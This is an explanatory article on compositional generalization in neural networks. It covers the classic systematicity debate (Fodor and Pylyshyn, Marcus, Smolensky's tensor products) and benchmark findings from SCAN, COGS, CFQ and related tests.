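# Compositional generalization in neural networks: why systems that learn the parts often fail to combine them

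## What is compositional generalization, and how is it tested?

Compositional generalization is the ability of a learning system to respond correctly to new combinations of parts that it has encountered separately. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) gives the example of a system that has learned "red" and "car" as separate concepts and should then be able to handle "red car". Neural networks sometimes manage this and sometimes fail badly. To test this ability, researchers control which combinations a network encounters during training and then evaluate it on others.

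Take a collection of pictures, each showing a single object in one of four shapes and one of four colors. Shape and color are the factors, meaning the ways in which the pictures vary. Cube and red are values of those factors, and a combination takes one value for each factor. The sixteen combinations form a grid. An experimenter trains a network to name the shape and color in some cells and holds back the rest:

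| | red | blue | green | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube | train | test | train | train |
| sphere | train | train | test | train |
| cylinder | train | train | train | test |
| cone | test | train | train | train |

The twelve training cells make up the training support, which is the set of combinations that occur in the training data, regardless of how many examples each has. A thousand different pictures of red cubes still fill only one cell. An in-distribution test uses new pictures from the same twelve cells, while a compositional test uses pictures from the other four, whose combinations did not appear in training. The blue cube is one of these unseen combinations, although training included blue objects of three other shapes and cubes in three other colors.

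In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) formally require that no test combination appear in the training data. If size is a third factor, a small blue cube is a proper test case only when the training data contain no small blue cubes. Each individual value, such as blue, must still occur somewhere in training. Otherwise the test measures extrapolation to an unseen value, which is a different and harder problem. They trained more than 5,000 image models on six datasets. Almost all were perfect in-distribution, but none generalized properly to unseen values.

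Compositional tests fall between those extremes and vary in difficulty. With three factors, an unseen combination may share two values with the most similar combination seen in training, or only one. Scores mostly fell as this overlap shrank. Earlier studies used different degrees of overlap, often without mentioning it, so their scores are hard to compare.

### Why not train on everything?

An experimenter could collect pictures of all sixteen cells, but this soon becomes impractical as factors are added, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Ten factors with ten values each give ten billion combinations from only a hundred values.

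A much smaller design can still show every value. Start from one anchor combination, say a red cube, and change one factor at a time. On the four-by-four grid, this fills one row and one column, or 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 cells. With ten factors of ten values, it takes 1 + 10 × 9 = 91 combinations, about one in every 110 million. Ten combinations would be enough to show each value once, but each color would then come with exactly one shape, so a network could report the color by looking only at the shape. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, note that the 91 combinations can be enough for a network to generalize to the whole grid, under certain conditions on how it represents what it sees.

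In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) state that the amount of data a learner needs should grow in proportion to the number of concepts if it recombines them, and exponentially if it does not.

### Why the training data cannot settle the unseen cells

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output. Its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine what output each input produces. Gradient descent trains the network by measuring its error on some training examples, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeating this many times. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits its input into a sequence of pieces and processes each piece using information from the others. Many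 networks have two stages: an encoder, which turns the input into a list of numbers called a representation, and a readout, which turns that representation into an answer.

Gradient descent responds only to errors on training examples, and those examples don't determine the answers for the four test cells. At least two kinds of function fit the twelve training cells with zero error. One identifies shape and color separately and reports both. Another is a lookup table with an entry for each training cell and an arbitrary answer for anything else. Since each of the four missing cells could receive any of sixteen answers, there are 16^4 = 65,536 ways to complete the grid without contradicting the training data, and only one is correct.

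Success on the blue cube therefore always depends on an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favor one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. The bias may come from the network's architecture or from the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to reach first. Experimenters can also impose one. For example, Uselis and colleagues analyze only linear readouts, which can only compute weighted sums, because a sufficiently powerful readout could memorize an answer for every representation and make almost any encoder look compositional.

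More data from the same cells would not help. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) proves this for scenes made of related objects. For any model of the observed arrangements, another model agrees with it on all of them but disagrees on a new arrangement.

Ejaz and Bareinboim give an example with two models of traffic. In the first, a car brakes if at least one of the signals controlling it shows "walk", or if a pedestrian is crossing in its path. The second is the same, except that an odd number of signals must show "walk". Both models include a 20% chance that the driver does the opposite. If no car in the data is controlled by more than one signal, "at least one" and "an odd number" are equivalent, so the models predict identical behavior. But when a car has two signals that both show "walk" and nobody is crossing, the first model gives an 80% chance of braking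 and the second gives 20%. Ejaz and Bareinboim conclude that a learner needs further assumptions about the causal structure, which no number of one-signal scenes can replace.

### Four kinds of recombination

The colored shapes test recombines the properties of a single object, which is the simplest case. Other tests recombine objects in a scene. SQOOP, one of the benchmarks that Sinha and colleagues survey, trains a network on yes-or-no questions about the relative positions of two objects, using only some pairs of objects, and then tests it on all pairs. With several objects, the network must also record which color belongs to which object, a task that researchers call binding. The list "red, blue, cube, sphere" is not enough, because it fits both a red cube beside a blue sphere and a blue cube beside a red sphere.

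Words in a sentence are the third kind. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) uses the classic example that anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". But words combine less regularly than the parts of the grid, because what a word contributes can depend on the words around it. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tests language models on contrasts of this type.

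The fourth kind applies functions in sequence, so that the output of one step becomes the input of the next. In PCFG SET, an artificial task designed by Hupkes and colleagues, each input is an instruction for editing a string. "Repeat A B C" should yield A B C A B C. Instructions can also be nested. For example, a network may have to swap the first and last letters of one string, repeat another string and join the two results. The steps may also interfere with one another. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) give transformers two six-by-six boards of digits and ask for a series of moves that turns one into the other. Each move shifts a row or column, or rotates a small block. A later move can partly undo an earlier one, so knowing what each move does alone is not enough.

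### New combinations and longer ones

Tests of compositional generalization often combine two abilities, systematicity and productivity, in a single score. Systematicity means that a system able to handle some combinations can also handle the others built from the same parts. Productivity is the ability to handle combinations longer or deeper than any in training, such as "A and B and C" after "A and B". Hupkes and colleagues test the two separately on PCFG SET. For systematicity, they test models on pairs of operations that were never adjacent in training, though each occurred in other contexts. For productivity, they train models on instructions with up to eight operations and test them on instructions with nine or more.

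It matters to test length and recombination separately because a long input usually contains new combinations too, so a failure on it could have either cause. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, did this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. They took language models that already had general training and rewarded them for correct solutions to puzzles with three or four numbers. To test length, they gave the models bigger puzzles. Within 32 attempts, the smallest model solved 68% of those with five numbers and 41% of those with six. To test recombination, they kept the size fixed and removed the pattern A/B + C and its four-number extensions from the practice puzzles. The model still learned to produce the missing patterns.

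The second result needs a qualification because the models could already write such expressions before the practice began, though very rarely for the right puzzle. The experiment also shows that length alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Among four-number solutions ending in a division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time when each side of the division held two numbers, but 61% of the time when the solution divided a single number by an expression containing the other three.

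Qi and colleagues observe that most tests of systematic generalization share only one criterion, productivity, which is the ability to handle longer examples than those in training. Yet a network can fail without any increase in length. Their largest transformer solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out board puzzles but 55.3% of a set that deliberately included moves whose effects cancel or hide one another. The gap remained among puzzles whose reference solutions were no longer than those in training.

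Vegner and colleagues revive the grades of systematicity that Hadley proposed for language learners in 1994. Weak systematicity covers new sentences in which every word keeps a position it already held in training. For example, a system trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" can process "Mary loves John". Quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded clauses. Strong systematicity requires handling a word in a position it never held in training, such as a noun that appeared only as an object in training but is a subject in the test. Many benchmarks are undemanding by this standard. The shape-and-color grid tests only weak systematicity, because color always plays the same role in it.

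### Disagreement over the definition

Researchers disagree about what makes a network compositional, and Hupkes and colleagues attribute part of the controversy over neural networks to this disagreement. The traditional principle, that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine, rules out very little by itself. For example, a dictionary that lists every sentence as one indivisible part with its own meaning satisfies it. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) also objects that the everyday definition makes compositionality all-or-nothing. It proposes a graded definition, in which a representation is compositional to the extent that it can express a great deal while remaining a simple function of symbolic parts.

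*Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) distinguishes compositional behavior, which an ordinary benchmark can measure, from compositional generalization, which requires information about the training data to judge. It is easy to tell whether a combination is unseen in the grid, but often impossible for a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

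The sharpest dispute is over whether behavior is the right thing to measure. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) argues that behavioral measures decide whether a learner is compositional, and that inspecting its internals answers the separate question of whether it merely implements a classical symbol-processing system. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) disagree in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They imagine a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table handles all four without error, but it doesn't explain why a mind that can handle one should be able to handle the other three. They consider that explanation part of systematicity, which was the point of Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks.

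Vegner and colleagues also want evidence about representations, partly because test scores are ambiguous. A good score shows little if a network could have earned it without generalizing compositionally. They cite animals that seemed to grasp the relation "same or different" until further experiments showed that some were responding to how varied the items were. A system may also score badly because it has suitable representations but fails to use them.

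Dhar and colleagues found that the two kinds of test gave different results for the same language models. On one test of whether adding an adjective preserves a sentence's implications, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a 2023 model, scored 78 out of 100 in its basic form and 18 after further training to follow instructions. Yet simple classifiers could recover the relevant information from the models' internal states consistently above chance, though this does not show that the models used it. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues in which the hidden variables of a task could be read from a transformer's internal activity, but the transformer still failed on new combinations of them. It succeeded only after the experimenters added a second network that took those variables as explicit input.

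## Why did critics say neural networks could not be systematic?

The demand that a theory explain systematicity, and not merely reproduce it, comes from a dispute about the human mind. In the 1980s a growing number of psychologists modeled thinking with networks of simple connected units, an approach they called connectionism. On the older, classical view, thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, roughly as in a computer program. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defended the classical view. Their central argument has four premises:

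1. Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Symbol systems explain this. They build both thoughts from the same parts by the same rule.
3. Networks as such do not explain it. It is possible to build a network that represents both thoughts, but just as easy to build one that represents only one of them.
4. A theory of the mind must explain why thought is systematic everywhere, and not just allow for it.

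If the premises hold, connectionists must accept either that networks are the wrong theory of thinking or that they describe only the machinery on which a symbol system runs. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as a theory of that machinery.

### What the argument requires

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. A tourist could memorize the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals, though they granted that this was an empirical question. They expected that an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

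The critics argued from systematicity rather than from productivity, people's apparent ability in principle to understand sentences of any length. Leading connectionists denied that people have this ability, pointing out how badly they cope with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity was harder to deny because it concerns short, ordinary sentences.

The classical explanation relies on constituent structure, meaning that a complex symbol contains its parts. Suppose English allows any sentence made of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, then "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are both sentences. The explanation also needs "John" to belong to the same category whether it is the subject or the object. A grammar with separate lists of nouns for subjects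 and objects would still build its sentences from parts, yet it could allow one of these sentences and exclude the other, so symbols do not guarantee systematicity by themselves either.

The networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind did not even represent the parts separately. One proposal of the time used a separate feature for each pairing of a person with a role, such as John-as-lover and John-as-loved. Inside the network, these two features had no more in common than either had with "has a handle", even though their labels look related. A network could therefore have one feature without the other. Similarly, it could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q".

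Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically. Its designer could, for example, adopt a policy of including "the girl loves John" whenever the network includes "John loves the girl". But they argued that the policy would then explain the systematicity, and that connectionism offered no mechanism to enforce it. A single network that passes a compositional test does not refute them, because they would still ask why it passed and whether every network of its kind must pass.

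The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1990 that the argument proves too much. Its reasoning about units and connections seems to apply to every network, including one that implements a symbol system, yet Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that such a network would be systematic. A defender can answer that the symbol system explains the systematicity in that case, but this limits the argument to networks whose representations lack structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, criticized the same weakness. They argued that structure could not be the main point of disagreement, because researchers had already made numerous attempts to build structured representations into networks.

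### Marcus on what training leaves out

A decade later the psychologist Gary Marcus shifted attention from what networks can represent to what they can learn. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998), he trained small networks on the identity function, which returns its input, using strings of ten binary digits. A network trained on all 1,024 strings learned the task perfectly. He then trained networks only on even numbers, which in binary always end in 0, and tested them on odd ones. They did not extend the function to the last digit. Given a string of ones, for example, a network returned ones followed by a 0. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples did not help.

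People answer differently from the network. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, gives a shorter version in which 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 are each paired with themselves. People asked what goes with 1111 say 1111. The answer 1110 fits the examples equally well, since the last digit was 0 in all of them, so the difference between people and the network here is one of inductive bias.

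The network's bias follows from backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how much each weight should change during gradient descent. In the networks Marcus studied, the change in a weight is

learning rate × error signal at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit.

When the last input digit is always 0, the sending unit's activity is 0 and so is the product, so the weights leading out of that unit keep their random starting values. The weights leading into the last output unit change only in response to that unit's own errors, which it can eliminate by always producing 0. What the other nine output units learn about copying does not carry over to it. More examples of the same kind would not fix this. By the same reasoning, a network that had learned to complete "a rose is a rose" for 999 different words would still fail on the thousandth.

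Marcus described the limit in terms of a training space, which contains every input made up only of feature values that occurred in training. His argument concerns unseen values, so it does not predict failure on the blue cube from the shape-and-color grid, which is an unseen combination inside this space. He left open how well networks generalize inside the space, noting that they sometimes succeed and sometimes don't.

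This distinction is less clear for language, because what counts as a value depends on how the experimenter encodes the input. Suppose a network has one set of input units for the subject of a sentence and another for the object. If Mary appears only as an object in training, the unit for Mary-as-subject is never active. "Mary loves John" then lies outside the training space, even though every word in it appeared in training. Under this encoding, Marcus's argument predicts that the network will fail to generalize systematically.

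A different encoding can remove the problem. Marcus points out that if a single unit holds a whole number, one connection with a weight of 1 will copy any number, familiar or not. He regards such a network as implementing a rule rather than as an alternative to rules. His 1998 argument also assumes that training adjusts each weight independently. It therefore does not show what transformers will do, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so training on a word in one position can affect how the network handles it in another.

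Some of Marcus's evidence that people generalize beyond their training space came from infants. He and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables in a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The infants then heard new syllables, and they looked longer when the pattern changed, for instance to "wo fe fe". Marcus took this as a sign that they had learned an abstract pattern. McClelland and Plaut argued that the infants might have relied on statistical information instead. Later researchers answered the challenge to neural networks by training them with meta-learning, in which a network practices on many small tasks.

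### Smolensky's tensor products

It is not obvious how a representation that is just a list of numbers could have constituents. Adding up a vector for each word does not work, because "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would have the same sum. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a solution that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It uses one set of vectors for the elements of a structure, called fillers, and another for the positions they occupy, called roles.

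A small example shows how this works. Let the fillers be John = (1, 3), loves = (1, 1) and Mary = (2, 1). Let the roles be subject = (1, 2, 2), verb = (2, 1, −2) and object = (2, −2, 1). To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role. The result is their outer product, or tensor product, here a grid with two rows and three columns. The sum of the three grids represents the sentence:

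| | top row | bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as subject | 1, 2, 2 | 3, 6, 6 |
| loves as verb | 2, 1, −2 | 2, 1, −2 |
| Mary as object | 4, −4, 2 | 2, −2, 1 |
| **John loves Mary** | **7, −1, 2** | **7, 5, 5** |

The first step in finding the subject is to multiply each row of the sum by the subject vector, number by number, and add the products within each row. The top row gives 7×1 + (−1)×2 + 2×2 = 9, and the bottom row gives 7×1 + 5×2 + 5×2 = 27. Dividing both totals by 9, the squared length of the subject vector, gives (1, 3), which is John. The same procedure with the object vector gives (2, 1), which is Mary.

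The other words drop out because the role vectors are at right angles. Multiplying the subject vector by the verb vector in this way gives 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×(−2) = 0, and the other pairs of roles also give 0. If the role vectors are not at right angles, the fillers can still be recovered exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, but reading them out then requires slightly different vectors.

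The same vectors give "Mary loves John" a different grid, with 6, 3, 3 in the top row and 9, −3, 3 in the bottom row. John contributes the same (1, 3) whether he is the lover or the loved, so the two roles no longer require unrelated features. Smolensky wanted the representations to have symbolic structure, but he wanted the processing to remain parallel and weigh many soft constraints at once. He thought networks that merely implemented symbol processing would be as brittle as earlier symbolic AI.

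Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin rejected this solution in 1990. They argued that a classical symbol for "John loves Mary" contains a symbol for John, so the second is present whenever the first is. In the example above, the vector (1, 3) does not appear in the final grid. It can be calculated from the grid, but they held that something that can only be calculated cannot cause anything. They also objected that the solution still did not guarantee systematicity, because a designer can give a network tensor products that cover both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but nothing about networks in general requires this.

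The complaint about causes is the weaker one. Chalmers trained a network to convert compressed representations of active sentences directly into representations of passive ones, without first extracting the words. So a network can carry out an operation that depends on sentence structure even when the parts are not separately present. The complaint about guarantees is harder to answer. Some later designs, such as TPR-Attention, build in tensor products, but in those cases the designer has supplied the structure.

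### Do ordinary networks develop this structure?

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for tensor products in networks that nobody had designed to use them. Smolensky is one of the coauthors. With their method, DISCOVER, they try to replace part of a trained network with an explicit tensor product.

Take a network that reverses lists of letters. Its encoder turns Q M Z into a vector, and its decoder turns the vector into Z M Q. The researchers start with a guess about the roles, for example that each letter's role is its position counted from both ends. They then fit a vector to each letter and each role, along with a matrix W and a vector b that can stretch, rotate and shift the result. The aim is for

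W(sum of filler ⊗ role) + b

to match the encoder's output as closely as possible, where ⊗ stands for the tensor product. Finally, they feed this substitute to the original decoder and count how often it still produces the entire list correctly.

The team tested four types of network on copying, reversing and interleaving lists. With positions counted from both ends, the substitute averaged 97.3% in the worst of the twelve pairings of network and task, and above 99% in the others. A substitute that recorded which letters were present but not their positions did poorly. Another, which identified each letter's role by its neighbors, did worse than the one based on positions, even though it had 729 roles instead of 21. Having enough adjustable numbers therefore doesn't alone explain the good fits.

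The method also worked on large language models. McCoy and colleagues replaced the representations of the task input in every layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three kinds of sentence rewriting. With the best choice of roles, average accuracy on every task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's.

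They then edited single parts of these representations. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the component for "polite" as a description of the object and added one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then typically produced the output for "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit on the six tasks, the intended change occurred 90.3% of the time on average. Changing the contribution of "polite" changed the output predictably even though the vector contains no separate copy of the word, which is direct evidence against the claim that such constituents cannot have effects.

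The networks might still have stored every pairing of word and role as a separate item, which would bring back the unrelated features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized. To check, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings while fitting DISCOVER. For example, it never saw a list with C in third place. If pairings were separate items, DISCOVER could only guess where to put the letters in the withheld pairings, and with three such letters it would be right at most one time in six. It did much better than that for nearly all the networks, although arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception. The researchers withheld pairings only from DISCOVER, not from the networks, so this did not test whether the networks generalize to unseen combinations.

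McCoy and colleagues see their results as support for a position between the two sides of the original dilemma, in which networks use symbolic structure but implement it only approximately. One finding that fits this view especially well comes from a separate decoder they trained to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's representation of the final period. At the middle layer, the decoder got 71% of sentences exactly right from GPT-OSS's own vectors, but 96% from the tidier tensor products.

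Yet networks with compositional representations often fail at compositional generalization. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the compositional structure may form only for combinations in a network's training data. Their example is word2vec, an older system that stores one vector per word in a table. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to the vector for "queen". But if "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would not have shaped its vector, and the relation would not hold even if the other vectors were well organized. If something similar happens in networks that compute their representations, a network could encode "John loves Mary" in terms of its parts but have no such encoding for "Mary loves John". McCoy and colleagues leave to future work whether this happens.

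## What happened when language networks met new combinations?

Modern experiments on how networks handle unseen combinations in language began with SCAN, an artificial task introduced by Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A network must translate simple English commands into sequences of actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
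| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

LTURN is a left turn on the spot. "Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "around right" means turning right and then acting, four times. The language has 13 words, which form 20,910 commands. An answer counts as correct only if the whole sequence is right.

Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which dominated machine translation at the time. An encoder reads the command word by word and condenses it into a vector, from which a decoder produces the actions one at a time. They tried 180 configurations and divided the commands into training and test sets in four ways:

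| Split | Training | Test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | a random 80% of commands | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| length | answers of up to 22 actions | answers of 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "turn left" | "turn left" only by itself, other commands in full | "turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |
| "jump" | "jump" only by itself, other commands in full | "jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |

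The networks needed few examples to do well on random splits. After training on only 4% of the language, one configuration got about 93% of new commands right. But these commands were not very new. Even a training set with 2% of the language contained every test phrase without "and" or "after", so the network only had to join familiar phrases.

On the length split, the networks failed partly because they ended their answers too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to continue until its answer had the right length, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

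### Why "jump" failed

"Jump" made up about a tenth of the training presentations, and the networks answered it correctly. They had also learned "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice", but they could not carry out "jump twice".

The result for "turn left" suggests an explanation. Although that command appeared only by itself, its action, LTURN, also occurred in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left and jump left". The decoder was therefore trained to produce LTURN within longer sequences, whereas in the "jump" split, JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump".

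The encoder had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs either. Lake and Baroni compared the vectors for commands by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine between "run" and "look" was 0.73, but the closest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. Nothing in training had led the network to represent "jump" like the other verbs, so what it learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump". Marcus's networks had failed on the last binary digit for a similar reason.

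Additional examples helped only gradually. With 8 combined "jump" commands in training, the best network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A system that had learned the rule for "twice" would not have needed any of these examples. Even the success on "turn left" was irregular, as one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

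### Was SCAN a fair test?

In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) conceded that Lake and Baroni's "jump" split arguably tests how quickly a network learns a new word more than whether it can combine words. They designed new splits in which every word was familiar. When they withheld only "jump around right" from training, a network got 98.4% of the test commands correct. When they withheld "around right" with every verb, it got 2.5%, even though the training commands included "around left" and showed in many other ways that "left" and "right" work alike.

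Training on commands with a single verb closed most of this gap. After training that included "look around right", the network handled "jump around right" almost perfectly. It could transfer a phrase from one verb to another, but it could not work out the phrase's meaning from "around" and "right".

SCAN can also be too easy. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, noticed that a network can produce many of its answers by moving through the command and translating as it goes, without keeping track of what it has already produced. To test this, they removed the connections that feed a decoder's previous output back into it. This raised one network's accuracy on "turn left" from 59.1% to 90.8%. When they reversed the task, so that the network had to recover a command from its actions, the same change lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 16.9%. A high score on SCAN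 may therefore come from a method that would fail on tasks whose outputs have more internal structure, such as translation.

The length split has a different flaw. According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), about 80% of the split's test commands contain a phrase of the form "walk around left thrice". Such a phrase alone requires 24 actions, so the 22-action limit excludes it from training. Most test commands are therefore new in structure as well as in length.

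### More verbs in training

SCAN has only four verbs of the "jump" type, so in the "jump" split a network is trained on just three such verbs in combination with other words. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added more verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", without enlarging the training set. "Jump" still appeared only once, by itself, and the test stayed the same. As verbs were added, ordinary transformers and recurrent networks improved until their test results were nearly perfect.

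The vector for "jump" also moved closer to those of the other verbs, which Patel and colleagues suggest may be why the networks began to treat it like them. The result considerably weakens the original conclusion, because it shows that standard networks have some bias toward the right solution, which three verbs were too few to reveal.

That bias is fragile, however. The extra verbs helped little when most of them appeared in only one or a few combined commands. Larger transformers did worse than smaller ones, possibly because they memorized the training set. In another experiment, Patel and colleagues trained a transformer on 50 verbs and then continued its training on the original SCAN data. It did very poorly on "jump" when all its weights could change, but was nearly perfect when they froze everything except the layers that represent input words and choose output actions. Further training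 on three verbs had apparently overwritten rules that already worked for "jump".

Combining "around" with "right" may be harder than using "jump" as a verb. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, converted commands into templates with open slots before training a small transformer on them. The transformer reached 47.8% on "jump" but only about 20% on "around right".

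### COGS and new sentence structures

SCAN covers only a tiny part of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, created a test with a much wider range of sentences, which a network must translate into logical forms that state who did what. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the correct answer is

\*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The agent is the one who eats, and the theme is what gets eaten. Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero.

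The test covers 21 types of generalization, with 1,000 sentences for each. Most are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar sentence structure where it did not occur in training. Three are structural, meaning that the structure itself is new:

| Type | Training sentence | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| lexical | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| structural | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |

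In the lexical example, many nouns appear as objects in training, but "hedgehog" appears only as a subject. In the structural example, phrases such as "on the plate" describe only objects in training, and the network must then attach one to a subject. The other two structural types nest clauses or phrases more deeply than in training, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced".

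Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two recurrent networks from scratch. All three scored between 96% and 99% on test sentences like those in training, but on the generalization set the transformer averaged 35% and the recurrent networks 32% and 16%. Accuracy varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random starting point. On the structural types, all three networks scored at or near zero. In 90.3% of the errors on deeper nesting, the network ended its answer too early.

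The lexical types proved much easier for later models. Patel and colleagues suggest that this is partly because COGS provides many examples, with 80 other verbs alongside the isolated one. Accuracy fell when they removed example words from the training data. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) reports that recent models were nearly perfect on each of 16 lexical types, while standard networks still had very low accuracy on the structural types.

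Some of the failures may be due more to the notation than to the meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the logical forms that strongly affect scores. A network could correctly identify who did what and still fail because its output is in the wrong format. COGS is therefore weaker evidence about whether networks can interpret new sentences, although some specialized parsers did produce the required forms for new structures.

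### CFQ and controlled differences

SCAN and COGS withhold combinations that their designers chose by hand. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues automated this choice in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019). Their dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. A network must translate each question into a database query.

They call the rules that generate a question "atoms" and the combinations of those rules "compounds". A test can use the same atoms as training but in different compounds. For example, training might include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", while the test asks "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?".

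To measure the difference, let p be a compound's share of the training data and q its share of the test data, after a weighting that avoids counting overlapping compounds twice. The compound divergence is

1 − sum of p^0.1 × q^0.9

over all compounds. It is 0 when the two sets have identical shares and 1 when they have no compounds in common. A compound that makes up 20% of the test data adds 0.20 to the sum if it also makes up 20% of the training data. If its share of training is only 2%, it still adds 0.16, but if it is absent it adds nothing. The measure therefore depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. For atoms, both exponents are 0.5, which gives more weight to differences in frequency. In the same example, a drop from 20% to 2% would reduce an atom's contribution to 0.06.

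An algorithm then builds the training and test sets one question at a time. It keeps the atom divergence at or below 0.02 and makes the compound divergence as large as possible, which for CFQ is about 0.7. The training set has about 96,000 questions.

Three types of network scored between 97% and 99% on random splits but only between 15% and 19% on splits with high compound divergence, where the combinations in the test differ greatly from those in training. Across many splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for at most 22%. Keysers and colleagues also divided SCAN in this way, and accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 1% and 6%. Every atom was about as common in training as in the test, so this failure cannot be due to a word that the network had seen only by itself.

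A CFQ score is harder to interpret than a COGS score. A compound divergence of 0.7 leaves some overlap between the training and test sets, and Kim and Linzen object that the split may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference.

The PCFG SET tests by Hupkes and colleagues measure systematicity and productivity. They also check whether a network treats synonyms alike, works out the smaller parts of an expression first, and applies a general rule to exceptions during training. Their transformer got 92% of ordinary test items right, but 72% on the systematicity test and 50% on the productivity test.

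### How much better training recovered

Many of these low scores came from networks with settings that researchers had borrowed from machine translation. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, changed the settings and obtained much better results from transformers:

| Test | Earlier transformer | Improved transformer |
|---|---|---|
| COGS | 35% | 81% |
| PCFG SET, systematicity | 72% | 96% |
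| PCFG SET, productivity | 50% | 85% |

One problem was early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out data stops improving. In COGS, the held-out data contained the same kinds of combinations as the training set. Networks soon became nearly perfect on them, so training ended while accuracy on new combinations was still rising. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's original code, without any other change, that accuracy rose from 35% to 65%.

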